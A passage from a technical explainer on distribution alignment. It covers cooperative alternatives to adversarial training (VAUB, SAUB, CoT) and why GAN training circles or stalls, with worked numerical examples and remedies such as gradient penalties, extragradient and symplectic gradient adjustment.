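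The first two terms replace the Jacobian. With an optimal decoder, their average is H(X) − H(Z), the entropy lost when the encoder turns records into codes. Suppose x follows N(0, 1) and the encoder halves it. Without noise, this loses log 2, or 0.693 nats, which matches the Jacobian formula. If the encoder also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the code's variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and only 0.347 nats are lost because the noise spreads the codes out again. As the noise shrinks to zero, the entropy lost approaches the value given by the Jacobian formula.

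An imperfect decoder makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds. The gap is KL(M, Q), as for AUB, plus the average KL divergence between the correct distribution over originals and the decoder's distribution.

**The β weight.** A flow preserves all the information in its input automatically, but an encoder does not. It could output the same Gaussian noise for every record, which would match the domains perfectly and make the codes useless. Gong, Usman and colleagues therefore give extra weight to reconstruction:

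−log p(x|z, d) + β [log q(z|x, d) − log Q(z)], with β at most 1.

At β = 0.1, reconstruction counts ten times as much relative to the other terms as it does at β = 1. But the loss then bounds the JSD minus a multiple of the information that the codes keep about the input, instead of the JSD alone, so a lower value can mean a closer match or better reconstruction.

In a VAE, Q is called the prior and is usually a fixed standard Gaussian. Earlier work on fair representations also used a fixed prior, starting with the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues in 2015. Gong, Usman and colleagues prove that this amounts to the VAUB loss plus KL(M, N(0, I)), a term unrelated to alignment. If two domains both map exactly to N(3, 1), they match perfectly, but a fixed prior of N(0, 1) still adds 4.5 nats to the loss. AlignFlow has the same problem in a different architecture, and learning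 Q solves it in both cases.

They tested the repair on the Adult census records, with men and women as the two domains. They compared VAUB with a bound from Moyer and colleagues and with the contrastive bound that Gupta and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to adversarial training. All three used the same encoder design and were trained only on the matching loss, without predicting income. A classifier trying to recover gender from the codes was right 99.7% of the time with Moyer's bound, 83.3% with Gupta's and 81.8% with VAUB. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so always guessing "man" on the full data would be right about 67% of the time. VAUB did only slightly better than Gupta's bound, and none of the three came close to removing gender.

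Many existing systems have a deterministic network with a discriminator attached to its output. Gong, Usman and colleagues propose a plug-in version of VAUB that replaces the discriminator without changing the network's architecture. During training, one adds noise of a learned size to the network's output and attaches a small decoder and a learnable Q. The network and these additions all minimise the VAUB loss, and one discards the additions after training. The researchers tested this in LAFTR, an adversarial method for fair representations, and in DANN, an adversarial method for domain adaptation. They also propose a noisy variant, which addresses the separate problem of flat gradients.

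### SAUB: learning only the slope of log Q

VAUB makes Q learnable, but Q must still have a density one can calculate. Gong, Usman and colleagues used simple choices such as a mixture of Gaussians. Gong, Lim and Inouye argue that such a Q distorts the codes, and their comparison suggests that the damage can be large. They used the same encoder and classifier design for every method, and VAUB classified 40.7% of USPS digits correctly when only MNIST had labels, and 45.3% of MNIST digits when only USPS had labels. Grover and colleagues list 82.2% and 69.6% for classifiers with no adaptation. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that VAUB's alignment lowered accuracy here, probably by matching the wrong digits with each other.

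With a more expressive Q, it is hard to ensure that the density integrates to one. A neural network can easily output a positive number for each code z, but turning these numbers into a density requires dividing by their integral over the whole space, which is intractable. The encoder doesn't need this integral, because it uses only the gradient of log Q(z) with respect to z. Dividing by a constant shifts log Q by the same amount everywhere, so the gradient doesn't change.

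The slope of log Q with respect to z is the score function, S(z). For Q = N(m, 1) it is m − z, which points from the code towards the mean. Gong, Lim and Inouye replace the term −log Q(z) in the VAUB loss with −S(z)·z, and treat S(z) as a constant while differentiating. If m = 1 and z = 2, the score is −1, so the new term is z, with a slope of +1. The original term, −log Q(z), has the same slope, z − m = +1. The encoder and decoder therefore receive the same gradients as they would from VAUB. Gong, Lim and Inouye call the result the score-based prior alignment upper bound, or SAUB.

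The score network learns by denoising score matching:

1. Take a code z from the encoder and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, giving z̃.
2. Ask the network, given z̃ and σ, to predict (z − z̃)/σ², which is an arrow from the noisy code back to the clean one.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its squared error.

Different clean codes can produce the same noisy one, so the network's best prediction is the average arrow, which equals the score of the noisy distribution. For example, if the codes follow N(1, 1) and σ = 0.1, the best prediction at z̃ = 2 is −1/1.01, or about −0.99, while the score without noise is −1. When σ is small, the network's output is close to the score of the pooled code distribution, which is the Q that makes the bound tight.

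Training alternates as in AUB. The encoder and decoder take a step with the score network frozen, and then the score network takes several steps with the encoder frozen.

Training uses two losses. The score network minimises its denoising error, while the encoder and decoder minimise the SAUB loss. The SAUB loss cannot train the score network, because its gradient with respect to that network is wrong. Gong, Lim and Inouye describe this as a bi-level problem, meaning one optimisation inside another. A better score network gives the encoder a more accurate gradient of the true bound, so the two models don't work against each other. But no single number goes down at every step, as AUB would with small enough steps.

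The value of the SAUB loss is also no longer an upper bound, because only its gradient is correct. In the example above, −S(z)·z is 2, while −log Q(z) is 1.42. A partly trained score network may not correspond to a density, since nothing forces its output vectors to be the gradient of a single function.

A cooperative set-up still needs care in practice. To keep the codes from drifting into regions where the score network has not been trained, Gong, Lim and Inouye normalise the encoder's output in each batch and add a small Gaussian score to cover the outlying regions. They report that poor initial weights can lead to bad alignment, so they chose the weight scale by grid search.

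**Stability compared with LSGM.** Latent score-based generative models (LSGM; Vahdat, Kreis and Kautz, 2021) also use a score network as the prior of a VAE. LSGM includes the denoising error in the encoder's loss. Differentiating this error with respect to the code requires differentiating through the score network, which involves the second derivative of log Q. That derivative is unreliable at low noise levels. SAUB avoids it by treating the score as fixed.

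Gong, Lim and Inouye compared the two with a known mixture of Gaussians as the prior and one pretrained score network for both methods. Only the encoder and decoder learned. They varied the smallest noise level and measured how well the codes fitted the known prior:

- **At 0.1 and 0.2,** LSGM did better than it did at 0.01, although less noise should give a more accurate score. SAUB behaved as theory predicts, improving from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.01.
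- **At 0.001,** LSGM diverged, with spikes in its reconstruction error. SAUB also got worse, but still fitted the prior better than LSGM had at 0.01.

This is good evidence that SAUB's gradient is the more stable of the two. It is weaker evidence about the stability of full training, because the prior was frozen, and the difficulty in practice comes from the encoder and the score network both changing.

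The results on digits are a better guide to whether the whole method works. SAUB scored 88.1% from MNIST to USPS and 85.5% in the other direction, about double VAUB's scores. Adding a penalty for changing the distances between pairs of images raised the scores to 91.4% and 92.7%. When the penalty measured distance with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, they reached 96.1% and 97.4%. CLIP adds outside knowledge of what images show, so the alignment loss alone does not explain these last scores.

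### A discriminator without the maximisation

All the methods so far replace the discriminator with a density model. *Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance* (Usman, Saenko and Kulis, 2017) keeps the discriminator and removes the maximisation.

Their discriminator is a logistic regression with a penalty, λ/2 times the squared size of its weights. Finding its best weights is a maximisation, but for this type of model there is an equivalent minimisation, known as the dual problem. The dual has one variable αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each data point in place of the discriminator's weights. At the solution, αᵢ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the wrong domain for that point. The best discriminator's score equals the minimum over the α of

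(1/2λ) ‖Σ αᵢxᵢ − Σ αⱼxⱼ‖² + Σ [α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α)],

where the first sum in the squared distance runs over one domain and the second over the other, and the α must add up to the same total in both. The map can now minimise the same expression, so the problem becomes min-min.

With one real point at 0, one mapped point at 2, and λ = 1, the best α is 0.337 for both points and the score is −1.05. Moving the mapped point to lower the score brings the point towards 0. When it reaches 0, both α are ½ and the score is −log 4 ≈ −1.386, the same minimum as in the GAN game.

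If all the α are equal, the squared distance estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure that compares the average features of two samples. The dual method can therefore be seen as MMD with changing weights, which are largest for the points hardest for the discriminator to classify.

Usman, Saenko and Kulis tested the dual objective by adapting a classifier from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to MNIST. They ran many combinations of learning rates and other settings, since nobody can tune these in practice without labels for the new domain. After 40 epochs (passes through the data), 52.3% of the dual runs beat the classifier with no adaptation, compared with 21.5% for a Wasserstein GAN objective, 17.1% for MMD and 6.9% for ADDA, an adversarial adaptation method. MMD with a fixed formula also involves no game but did worse than the Wasserstein GAN, so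 the lack of a game cannot fully explain the dual's better results.

The discriminator has an exact dual if it is logistic regression on the raw features or on a fixed transformation of them (a kernel), but not if it is a neural network. Minimising the dual also cannot remove differences between distributions that the discriminator cannot detect. For example, logistic regression on the raw features cannot distinguish 0 from an even mix of −1 and +1.

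### CoT: cooperative training for text

Text poses a different problem because a GAN generator learns from gradients that pass back through its output, and a word cannot be changed by a small amount. Earlier text GANs used reinforcement learning, which gives very noisy gradients. *CoT* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) proposes cooperative training, which replaces the discriminator with a second model, called the mediator.

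The generator G is a language model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. The mediator is a second language model, trained by maximum likelihood on an equal mix of real and generated sentences, so it plays the role of Q. The generator then trains to bring its next-word probabilities closer to the mediator's. No Jacobian is needed, because a language model can calculate the probability of any sentence it produces and so estimate its own entropy.

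Lu and colleagues say that CoT turns the min-max game into a joint maximisation. The single objective that they write down for both models is

E[log M(real sentence)] + E[log M(generated sentence)],

where M is the mediator. This can't be the generator's objective. Suppose there are only two possible sentences and the mediator gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The generator would score highest by always producing the first one (−0.51, against −0.67 for matching the mediator), which is a complete loss of variety. The objective that Lu and colleagues derive for the generator a page earlier has an extra term that rewards entropy, and with it the best choice is to match the mediator exactly.

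There is a loss that both models share, but it is a different one:

½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(G, M),

where P is the distribution of real text. This is the upper bound on JSD with the mediator as Q. The mediator's training lowers it, and so does the generator's derived objective. The two models do cooperate on one loss, then, though not on the one in the paper's summary formula.

The algorithm also departs from this loss by training the generator on only part of the loss's gradient. Changing the generator alters the next-word probabilities after each partial sentence, and it also alters which partial sentences come up. Lu and colleagues drop the part of the gradient that comes from the second effect, which produces most of the noise. On synthetic data, they compared the partial gradient with the full one every 100 steps, using 3,000 generated sentences each time. They report that the two point in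 similar directions and that the partial one varies less.

In that synthetic test, a fixed random network generated the "real" data, so the true probabilities were known. The average surprise of generated sentences under the true distribution was 8.19 for CoT and 9.08 for ordinary maximum-likelihood training (lower is better). The surprise of real sentences under the generator, which rises when the generator misses part of the data, was 7.54 for CoT at its best and 7.60 for maximum likelihood. CoT therefore mostly improved quality, with similar coverage, and took about three times as much computing time per epoch.

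Lu and colleagues also tried training the second model on real text alone. This version sometimes crashed or diverged, because the second model had not been trained on the generator's mistakes and gave unpredictable probabilities for them. When training succeeded, this version scored slightly higher on overlap with real news text but worse on a measure that is also sensitive to variety.

The weak point of CoT is the mediator, which easily overfits without regularisation. The generator's sentences then keep scoring better under the true distribution while the JSD gets worse. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the mediator's units during training, but they do not consider this a full solution. *Triple-to-Text* (2019), which proposes a competing method, reports that on complicated data the mediator tends to copy the generator rather than the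 mixture. If the copy is exact, KL(G, M) is zero and the generator gets no gradient, however far it is from the real text. The ½ KL(P, M) term would keep the shared loss above zero, but only the mediator can lower that term.

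## Why does adversarial training go round in circles?

A cooperative method lowers one loss, so small enough steps always make progress. Adversarial training is a game with no single loss for both networks to lower, so they can each follow their own gradients correctly and never reach the solution, as the shift example shows.

### The shift example as a game

The real data follow N(0, 1) and the mapped data follow N(θ, 1). This time the auxiliary model is a linear critic with one parameter, ψ, which gives the point x a score of ψx. Daskalakis and colleagues use the same kind of critic. The payoff is the average score of the mapped data, ψθ, minus the average score of the real data, 0. The payoff is therefore θψ. The critic adjusts ψ to raise it, and the map adjusts θ to lower it. The game's only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the distributions match and the critic scores every point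 0.

The payoff has slope ψ with respect to θ, and slope θ with respect to ψ. If both players update at the same time with step size η, then

new θ = θ − ηψ

new ψ = ψ + ηθ.

Suppose training starts at θ = 2 with a flat critic and η = 0.1. The mapped data lie to the right of the real data, so the critic's slope ψ grows and pushes θ to the left. After 16 steps θ is −0.05, which is almost a perfect match, but ψ has grown to 2.17, so the map keeps moving left. ψ starts to fall only once θ is negative, and by the time ψ is back near zero, θ is about −2.3. Then the same thing happens in the other direction. After 63 steps the pair has gone once around the equilibrium, and θ is 2.74, further from the equilibrium than at the start.

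*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, θ² + ψ², by exactly 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance itself grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, reaching about 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but cannot reverse it.

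GAN training usually alternates the updates instead, so that the second player responds to the first player's new position. In this game, alternating updates keep θ² + ψ² − ηθψ constant, so the pair (θ, ψ) moves around a slightly flattened circle, always between 1.95 and 2.05 from equilibrium.

The standard version of this example in the literature is the Dirac-GAN, from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). All the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs the single number θ, and the discriminator's score is ψx. The objective is f(ψθ) plus a constant, where f depends on the type of GAN. Setting f(t) = t gives the game above. With the original GAN loss, the slope of f at zero is ½, so near equilibrium the same motion happens at half the speed. Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² never changes when the steps are infinitely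 small, so the step size does not cause the circling.

### Opposite signs

The parameters circle because of how each affects the other's update. In the game, raising ψ by 1 changes θ's update direction by −1, and raising θ by 1 changes ψ's update direction by +1. Neither parameter affects its own update. The matrix of these effects, the Jacobian of the update, has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

The eigenvalues of this matrix describe the motion near equilibrium. The distance shrinks if the real part is negative, and the pair rotates if the imaginary part is nonzero. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance along an eigenvalue λ by |1 + ηλ|. Here the eigenvalues are ±i, which is pure rotation, and a step size of 0.1 gives the factor |1 + 0.1i| = √1.01 from above.

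The cooperative version uses a density model N(m, 1) and the bound m²/4 + (θ − m)²/4. The rows of its matrix are (−½, ½) for θ and (½, −1) for m. The off-diagonal entries are equal because both are minus the same mixed second derivative of the loss. The matrix is minus the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric and therefore has only real eigenvalues, here 1.309 and 0.191. With η = 0.1, each training step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 0.869 in one direction and 0.981 in the other, without rotation. In a game, one player descends the payoff and the other ascends it, so the mixed derivative appears once with each sign.

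A single shared loss is enough to prevent rotation, but it isn't necessary. SAUB, the score-based method, trains its encoder and its score network on different losses. In the shift example with a one-parameter score m − z, its matrix has rows (−½, ½) and (1, −2). This matrix is no longer symmetric, but its off-diagonal entries have the same sign. For a 2 × 2 matrix, that guarantees real eigenvalues, so the training doesn't rotate. With millions of parameters, real eigenvalues are no longer guaranteed.

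### Potential and rotating parts

Most games both pull towards an equilibrium and rotate around it. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separate the two effects. They collect the gradient of each player's own loss into one list and differentiate the list with respect to all the parameters, which gives a matrix H. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

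H = S + A, where S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and A = ½(H − Hᵀ).

If A is zero everywhere, as in the cooperative bound, the game is a potential game, and the players in effect descend one function together. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. Its motion conserves a quantity, as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy. In the game θψ, that quantity is ½(θ² + ψ²).

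Rotation requires each player's slope to depend on the other player's parameter, so opposed interests alone don't cause it. Suppose one player controls x and has the loss x² + y², and the other controls y and has the loss −(x² + y²). This game is zero-sum, but neither player's slope depends on the other's parameter, so A is zero and there is no rotation.

Strong rotation also forces small steps in games that do converge. Balduzzi and colleagues give the first player the loss ½x² + 10xy and the second ½y² − 10xy. The squared terms pull both players to zero, while the xy terms make them rotate around it. The Jacobian of the update direction has eigenvalues −1 ± 10i. Without the xy terms, gradient descent would converge at any step size below 2. With them, the step size must be below 2/101, or about 0.02. In their experiment, gradient descent converged very slowly at 0.01, diverged slowly at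 0.032 and diverged quickly at 0.1.

Symplectic gradient adjustment counters this circling by adding Aᵀ times the gradient list to the gradient list itself before each update. In the game θψ this extra term is (θ, ψ), so subtracting it moves both parameters straight towards zero. With η = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the distance from zero then shrinks by a factor of 0.906 per step. Computing the term takes about two extra backward passes. In a test on a small GAN trained on data with 16 separate clusters, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later jumped between them under plain simultaneous updates, but settled on all 16 under the adjusted updates.

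The split applies to the matrix at each point, not to the game as a whole. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that a game's gradients cannot, in general, be written as those of one potential game plus those of one Hamiltonian game.

### Why thin data make it worse

The linear payoff has no damping at all. The original GAN loss has some, provided that the data are spread out. Mescheder and colleagues derive the eigenvalues for a discriminator with score ψx when both distributions have standard deviation σ. With the original loss they are

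−σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − ¼).

For the shift example, σ is 1 and the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i. With η = 0.1, the distance is multiplied by 0.976 at each step, so an ordinary GAN does solve this problem.

But the damping depends on the variance. If σ is 0.1, the real part is only −0.0025 while the rotation is close to its fastest, so a step size of 0.1 now sends the pair outwards. The step size has to be below 0.02, and at σ = 0, which is the Dirac-GAN, no step size is small enough.

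Mescheder and colleagues, like others before them, think photographs are closer to the second case. Almost every change to a photograph's pixels produces something that is not a photograph, so the data lie on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. The data have hardly any spread in directions that leave the sheet, so nothing pushes the discriminator's slope in those directions back to zero. Even a generator that starts exactly on the real distribution can be pushed off it.

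One remedy is instance noise, which adds Gaussian noise to the real and generated images and so increases σ in the formula. At σ² = 2 the imaginary part disappears, and near equilibrium the game behaves like ordinary minimisation. However, the generator then learns from blurred data.

### Gradient penalties

A more common remedy is to damp the discriminator directly. The R1 penalty subtracts

(γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real samples

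from the discriminator's objective, where ∇D(x) is the slope of its score with respect to the input and γ is a weight. R2 is the same penalty at generated samples. In the shift example the slope of the critic is ψ everywhere, so R1 and R2 are both γψ²/2. The critic's update becomes

new ψ = ψ + η(θ − γψ).

With γ = 1 the eigenvalues are −½ ± 0.87i, and the pair now spirals inwards. At η = 0.1 its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 0.954 per step, which is faster than the cooperative loss, whose slower direction shrinks by a factor of 0.981. So a game is not necessarily slower to solve than a shared loss, but the ranking depends on the step size. At η = 1 the cooperative loss still converges, by a factor of 0.809 per step, while the penalised game circles forever.

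The rotation vanishes at γ = 2, but too large a penalty slows training. At γ = 10, the critic reacts so weakly that it gives the map little direction, and the distance shrinks by only about 1% per step.

The penalty has to pull the critic's slope towards zero. The older penalty of WGAN-GP, a widely used Wasserstein GAN, pulls the size of the slope towards 1 instead. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this fails because a critic with a non-zero slope pushes the generator away even when it already produces the right distribution. In Mescheder and colleagues' tests, WGAN-GP did not converge on the Dirac-GAN. Daskalakis and colleagues tried WGAN-GP, momentum and extra critic steps on the shift game, and each narrowed the cycle but did not remove it.

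For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the steps are small enough, and the networks meet some conditions, including that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. In their experiments on ImageNet and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training quickly collapsed without a penalty and was stable with R1. Being close to equilibrium is a strong assumption early in training, and Huang and colleagues report a test in which training with R1 alone diverges.

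### Looking one step ahead

Penalties change the game. Another group of methods keeps the game and changes the steps. *RAMPAGE* (2026) describes the extragradient method, which dates from the 1970s, as the remedy that the field overwhelmingly relies on:

1. Take a trial step with the current gradients.
2. Compute the gradients at the trial point.
3. Return to the starting point and take the real step with the new gradients.

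From θ = 2 and ψ = 0 with η = 0.1, a plain step moves to (2, 0.2). The map stays where it is because the critic is flat and gives it no gradient. Extragradient uses (2, 0.2) only as a trial point, computing the gradients there and applying them from the starting point. The critic has slope 0.2 at the trial point, so the real step moves the map too and ends at (1.98, 0.2). The distance from (0, 0) falls from 2 to 1.99, whereas the plain step increases it to 2.01.

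Gidel and colleagues show that each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. The distance itself is multiplied by 0.995 at η = 0.1 and by 0.866 at η = 0.7, so this remedy works best with large steps. Each update also requires two gradient computations.

Optimistic methods save the second computation by guessing. They assume that the gradient will change as much as it did last time, and use

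new θ = θ − 2η × (current slope) + η × (previous slope).

Gidel and colleagues reach the same rule another way, by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point. On the shift game at η = 0.1, the rule's factor is again 0.995. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that optimistic steps converge on every game with a payoff of the form xᵀAy, and that this holds for the final parameters, not only their average.

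These ideas have brought modest gains on images. Gidel and colleagues combined them with Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, and improved FID and the older Inception Score by 4–6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Daskalakis and colleagues also improved the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 with an optimistic version of Adam.

### Separate learning rates

Letting the critic learn faster than the map does not make the shift game converge. With step sizes a for the map and b for the critic, the eigenvalues of the update are ±i√(ab), so the motion is still pure rotation. Mescheder and colleagues found that using two learning rates did not help on the Dirac-GAN either.

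Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove a general version of this. On every game with a payoff of the form xᵀBy, plain updates fail to converge if the step sizes are always nonnegative, the same for both players, or constant over time. A schedule that avoids all three can converge. In the simplest one, the map takes a step of +h while the critic takes a step of −h, and then they swap signs. If they start at (2, 0) with h = 0.1, the first step moves the critic the wrong way, to ψ = −0.2. The second moves the map to 1.98 and the critic back to 0. Every pair of steps multiplies both parameters by 1 − h², or 0.99.

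Separate learning rates do help once something else provides damping. With R1 at γ = 1, keeping the map's rate at 0.1 and raising the critic's to 0.2 improves the factor from 0.954 to 0.906. This may be why practitioners find two rates useful even though they cannot stop the rotation on their own.

The table compares the methods on the shift example. Each starts at a distance of 2 from equilibrium and takes 100 steps of size 0.1. For the cooperative loss, distance means how far θ and m are from zero.

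| Method | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1.005 | 3.29 |
| Alternating updates | 1 on average | about 2 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 1.22 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.995 | 1.22 |
| Alternating negative steps | 0.995 on average | 1.21 |
| Cooperative loss | 0.981 in the slower direction | 0.25 |
| R1 with weight 1 | 0.954 | 0.02 |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | 0.906 | 0.0001 |

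### Averaging the path

If the parameters circle the solution, their average should be close to it. Gidel and colleagues prove this for alternating updates on the shift game. With simultaneous updates, the parameters spiral outward and their average diverges too.

Averaging the weights of neural networks works well in practice, although Daskalakis and colleagues thought it a poor option because the theory covers only much simpler games. Most leading GANs since 2017 have kept a running average of the generator's weights, updated slightly at every step, and used it to make the final images.

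In the usual set-up, the running average of the generator has no influence on training. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) add a loss that penalises the generator for producing images that differ from those of its running average. Because the average lags behind, this loss opposes movement in whatever direction the generator has recently been going. On the Dirac-GAN, ordinary averaging gives a narrower orbit that still doesn't converge, while the extra loss turns the orbit into an inward spiral. They prove that, in continuous time and near the equilibrium, any positive weight on the loss is enough for convergence.

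On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the method lowered ProjectedGAN's FID from 3.90 to 3.15 but slightly worsened StyleNAT's, from 2.17 to 2.27. The method compares images using a pretrained network, which could bias FID in its favour because FID also relies on one. But ProjectedGAN also did much better on a version of FID that uses an untrained network, so the gain is probably not just an artefact.

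### Solvers for domain-adversarial training

Adversarial training can adapt a classifier to new data using an encoder, a classifier and a domain discriminator. The encoder cooperates with the classifier and competes with the discriminator. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analyse this as a three-player game in *Domain Adversarial Training*, and argue that much of its instability comes from the way gradient descent approximates a smooth path in discrete steps.

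Near an equilibrium that would attract the networks if they moved continuously, gradient descent takes straight steps along a curved path, so each step lands a little too far from the equilibrium. For an eigenvalue a + ib with a < 0 and |b| > |a|, Acuna and colleagues derive an upper limit of 2|a|/(b² − a²) on the step size. For Balduzzi and colleagues' game, with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i, this gives 0.0202, close to the exact limit of 0.0198.

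Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with a Runge–Kutta method, a standard tool for solving differential equations. The second-order version (RK2) takes a trial step, as extragradient does, but then moves along the average of the old and new gradients. In the game with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1.35 per step and RK2 by 0.987. But in the shift game, which is pure rotation, RK2 follows the circle almost perfectly and never moves inwards. The method removes an error that gradient descent adds, but the inward pull has to come from the game itself, so Acuna and colleagues assume an equilibrium that already attracts.

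In the VisDA benchmark, a classifier learns from labelled computer renderings and has to recognise objects in real photographs. With the RK2 solver, the accuracy of DANN, the original domain-adversarial method, rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. The RK2 runs also used a higher learning rate and a batch size of 128, so the solver may not account for the whole gain. The comparison for f-DAL, a newer method, is cleaner because only the solver and the learning rate changed. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% after 29,500 iterations to 76.4% after 10,500. RK2 needs two gradients per iteration, so the f-DAL run used about 30% less gradient computation.

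In the same study, extragradient finished behind plain gradient descent when adapting from MNIST to USPS digits, and it could not train at learning rates above 0.006. Yet on the game with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i, it would easily beat RK2 at a step size of 0.1, multiplying the distance to equilibrium by 0.805 at each step. Two-parameter games explain why training rotates, but they poorly predict which remedy will work best on a large network.

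### Controlled-Minimax

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, October 2026) borrows from control theory, the study of how to steer a moving system with feedback. It treats the two networks' parameters as a moving object whose velocity is given by the gradients, and adds two forces that depend on that velocity. The first is friction, with strength λ. The second, with strength β, pushes each network according to the other's velocity.

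They added the method to StyleGAN2-ADA, an established image generator, and trained for seven days on each dataset. FID fell from 3.37 to 2.91 on CIFAR-10, from 10.48 to 8.18 on photographs of cats, and from 7.81 to 5.46 on FFHQ. Training was also steadier. Over the last day, FID varied by 0.02 with the new method and 0.24 with the baseline on CIFAR-10, and by 0.16 and 0.39 respectively on FFHQ. The StyleGAN series already uses the R1 gradient penalty, according to Huang and colleagues, so these gains are in addition to its effect.

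Each headline score is the best result from nine settings of λ and β, so it overstates the method's improvement. But 25 of the 27 settings across the three datasets beat the baseline, so the improvement can't come entirely from picking the best setting. The reported ranges show variation within a run, not between repeated runs.

The theory explains these results less well. Luo and colleagues prove that the velocity shrinks to zero exponentially if λ is large enough, which is weaker than proving that training reaches the equilibrium. The game θψ with λ = 3 and β = 0 meets the theorem's condition. In this game, a pair that starts at (2, 0) with the velocity given by its gradients comes to rest at (1.8, 0.6), a distance of 1.90 from the equilibrium.

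The practical algorithm also differs from the system in the proof. It uses gradients in place of velocities, so the friction term only reduces each player's learning rate by a fraction λ, which is at most 10% in the image experiments. The other term adds β times the gradient for each discriminator parameter to the update of the generator parameter at the same position in the list, although nothing connects the two parameters. On the game θψ, the update as printed spirals inwards only if β is negative, and the image experiments list only positive values. The proof covers continuous time, and Luo and colleagues leave the stability of discrete steps to future work.

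## Why do the gradients vanish?

Adversarial training can stall as well as circle, because the discriminator can give the map almost no gradient. In the shift example at θ = 10, the two bell curves are ten standard deviations apart. The JSD is within a millionth of a nat of its maximum, 0.693, and its slope with respect to θ is about 0.000002. Gradient descent on the exact JSD, with a step size of 0.1, would need almost two million steps to bring θ from 10 down to 5.

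### Perfect discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that image GANs are usually in this position. Suppose first that the real and generated data occupy two separate regions with a gap between them. D can then output 1 everywhere within a third of the gap's width of the real region, output 0 within the same distance of the generated region, and pass smoothly from 1 to 0 in the middle. This D never makes a mistake, so V reaches its ceiling of 0 and the JSD is log 2. D is also constant around every generated sample, so moving a sample slightly does not change D's output, and the generator gets a gradient of exactly zero.

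This can happen even when no gap separates real and generated images. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image outputs 12,288 numbers, but its images can vary in at most 100 independent directions. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the outputs of such a network fill no volume in the space of images, and they cite evidence that real photographs also lie on a thin set. Two thin sets usually share almost nothing, just as two curves drawn on paper cross at a few points. If the curves coincided along a stretch, an arbitrarily small random nudge would separate them there. A perfect discriminator therefore exists even when the sets cross, and the JSD is log 2 however close they lie.

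*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the simplest example. The real data lie on a vertical line segment, and the map outputs the same segment moved sideways by θ. The JSD is log 2 at both θ = 5 and θ = 0.001 and drops to zero only at θ = 0, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Zhao points out that the JSD is not mathematically defective here, since the two segments are perfectly distinguishable and the JSD measures only that.

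### Why a better discriminator can be worse

At θ = 10 the optimal discriminator has the score 50 − 10x, and the slope of the generator's loss, the average of log(1 − D), is about 0.000004. A badly trained discriminator with the score 5 − x has the same cut-off at x = 5 but is much less confident. With this discriminator, the slope is 0.011, more than 2,000 times as large.

Arjovsky and Bottou prove a general version for data on thin or separate sets. If the output and slope of D are both within ε of the perfect discriminator's, then the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. The gradient therefore goes to zero as ε does.

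They also tested this on a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN for images. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images looked very good. The generator's gradient shrank quickly, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps. The generator's loss follows the JSD only if the discriminator is close to its optimum, where there is almost no gradient.

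The choice remains even when the generator is good. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) point out that finite sets of real and generated samples share no points, even when the distributions match. Some discriminator can therefore always separate the training data perfectly, and the original GAN loss rewards this. They show that a network with one hidden layer can separate the two sets by a fixed margin, and that for real datasets it would need between a few million and hundreds of millions of parameters, about the size of the discriminators people use. Taking only one discriminator step per generator step helps because it keeps the discriminator from separating the data perfectly.

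D is flat at the samples, so it must be steep somewhere between them. If D's outputs at a real point and a generated point differ by 0.5 and the points are 0.01 apart, D has a slope of at least 50 somewhere on the line between them. Thanh-Tung and colleagues explain that a generated sample landing in such a steep region can dominate the average gradient of its batch.

### What the non-saturating loss changes

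The non-saturating loss, which trains the generator to raise log D, keeps its gradient when D confidently rejects a sample. With the optimal discriminator, the slope of this loss at θ = 10 is 10.

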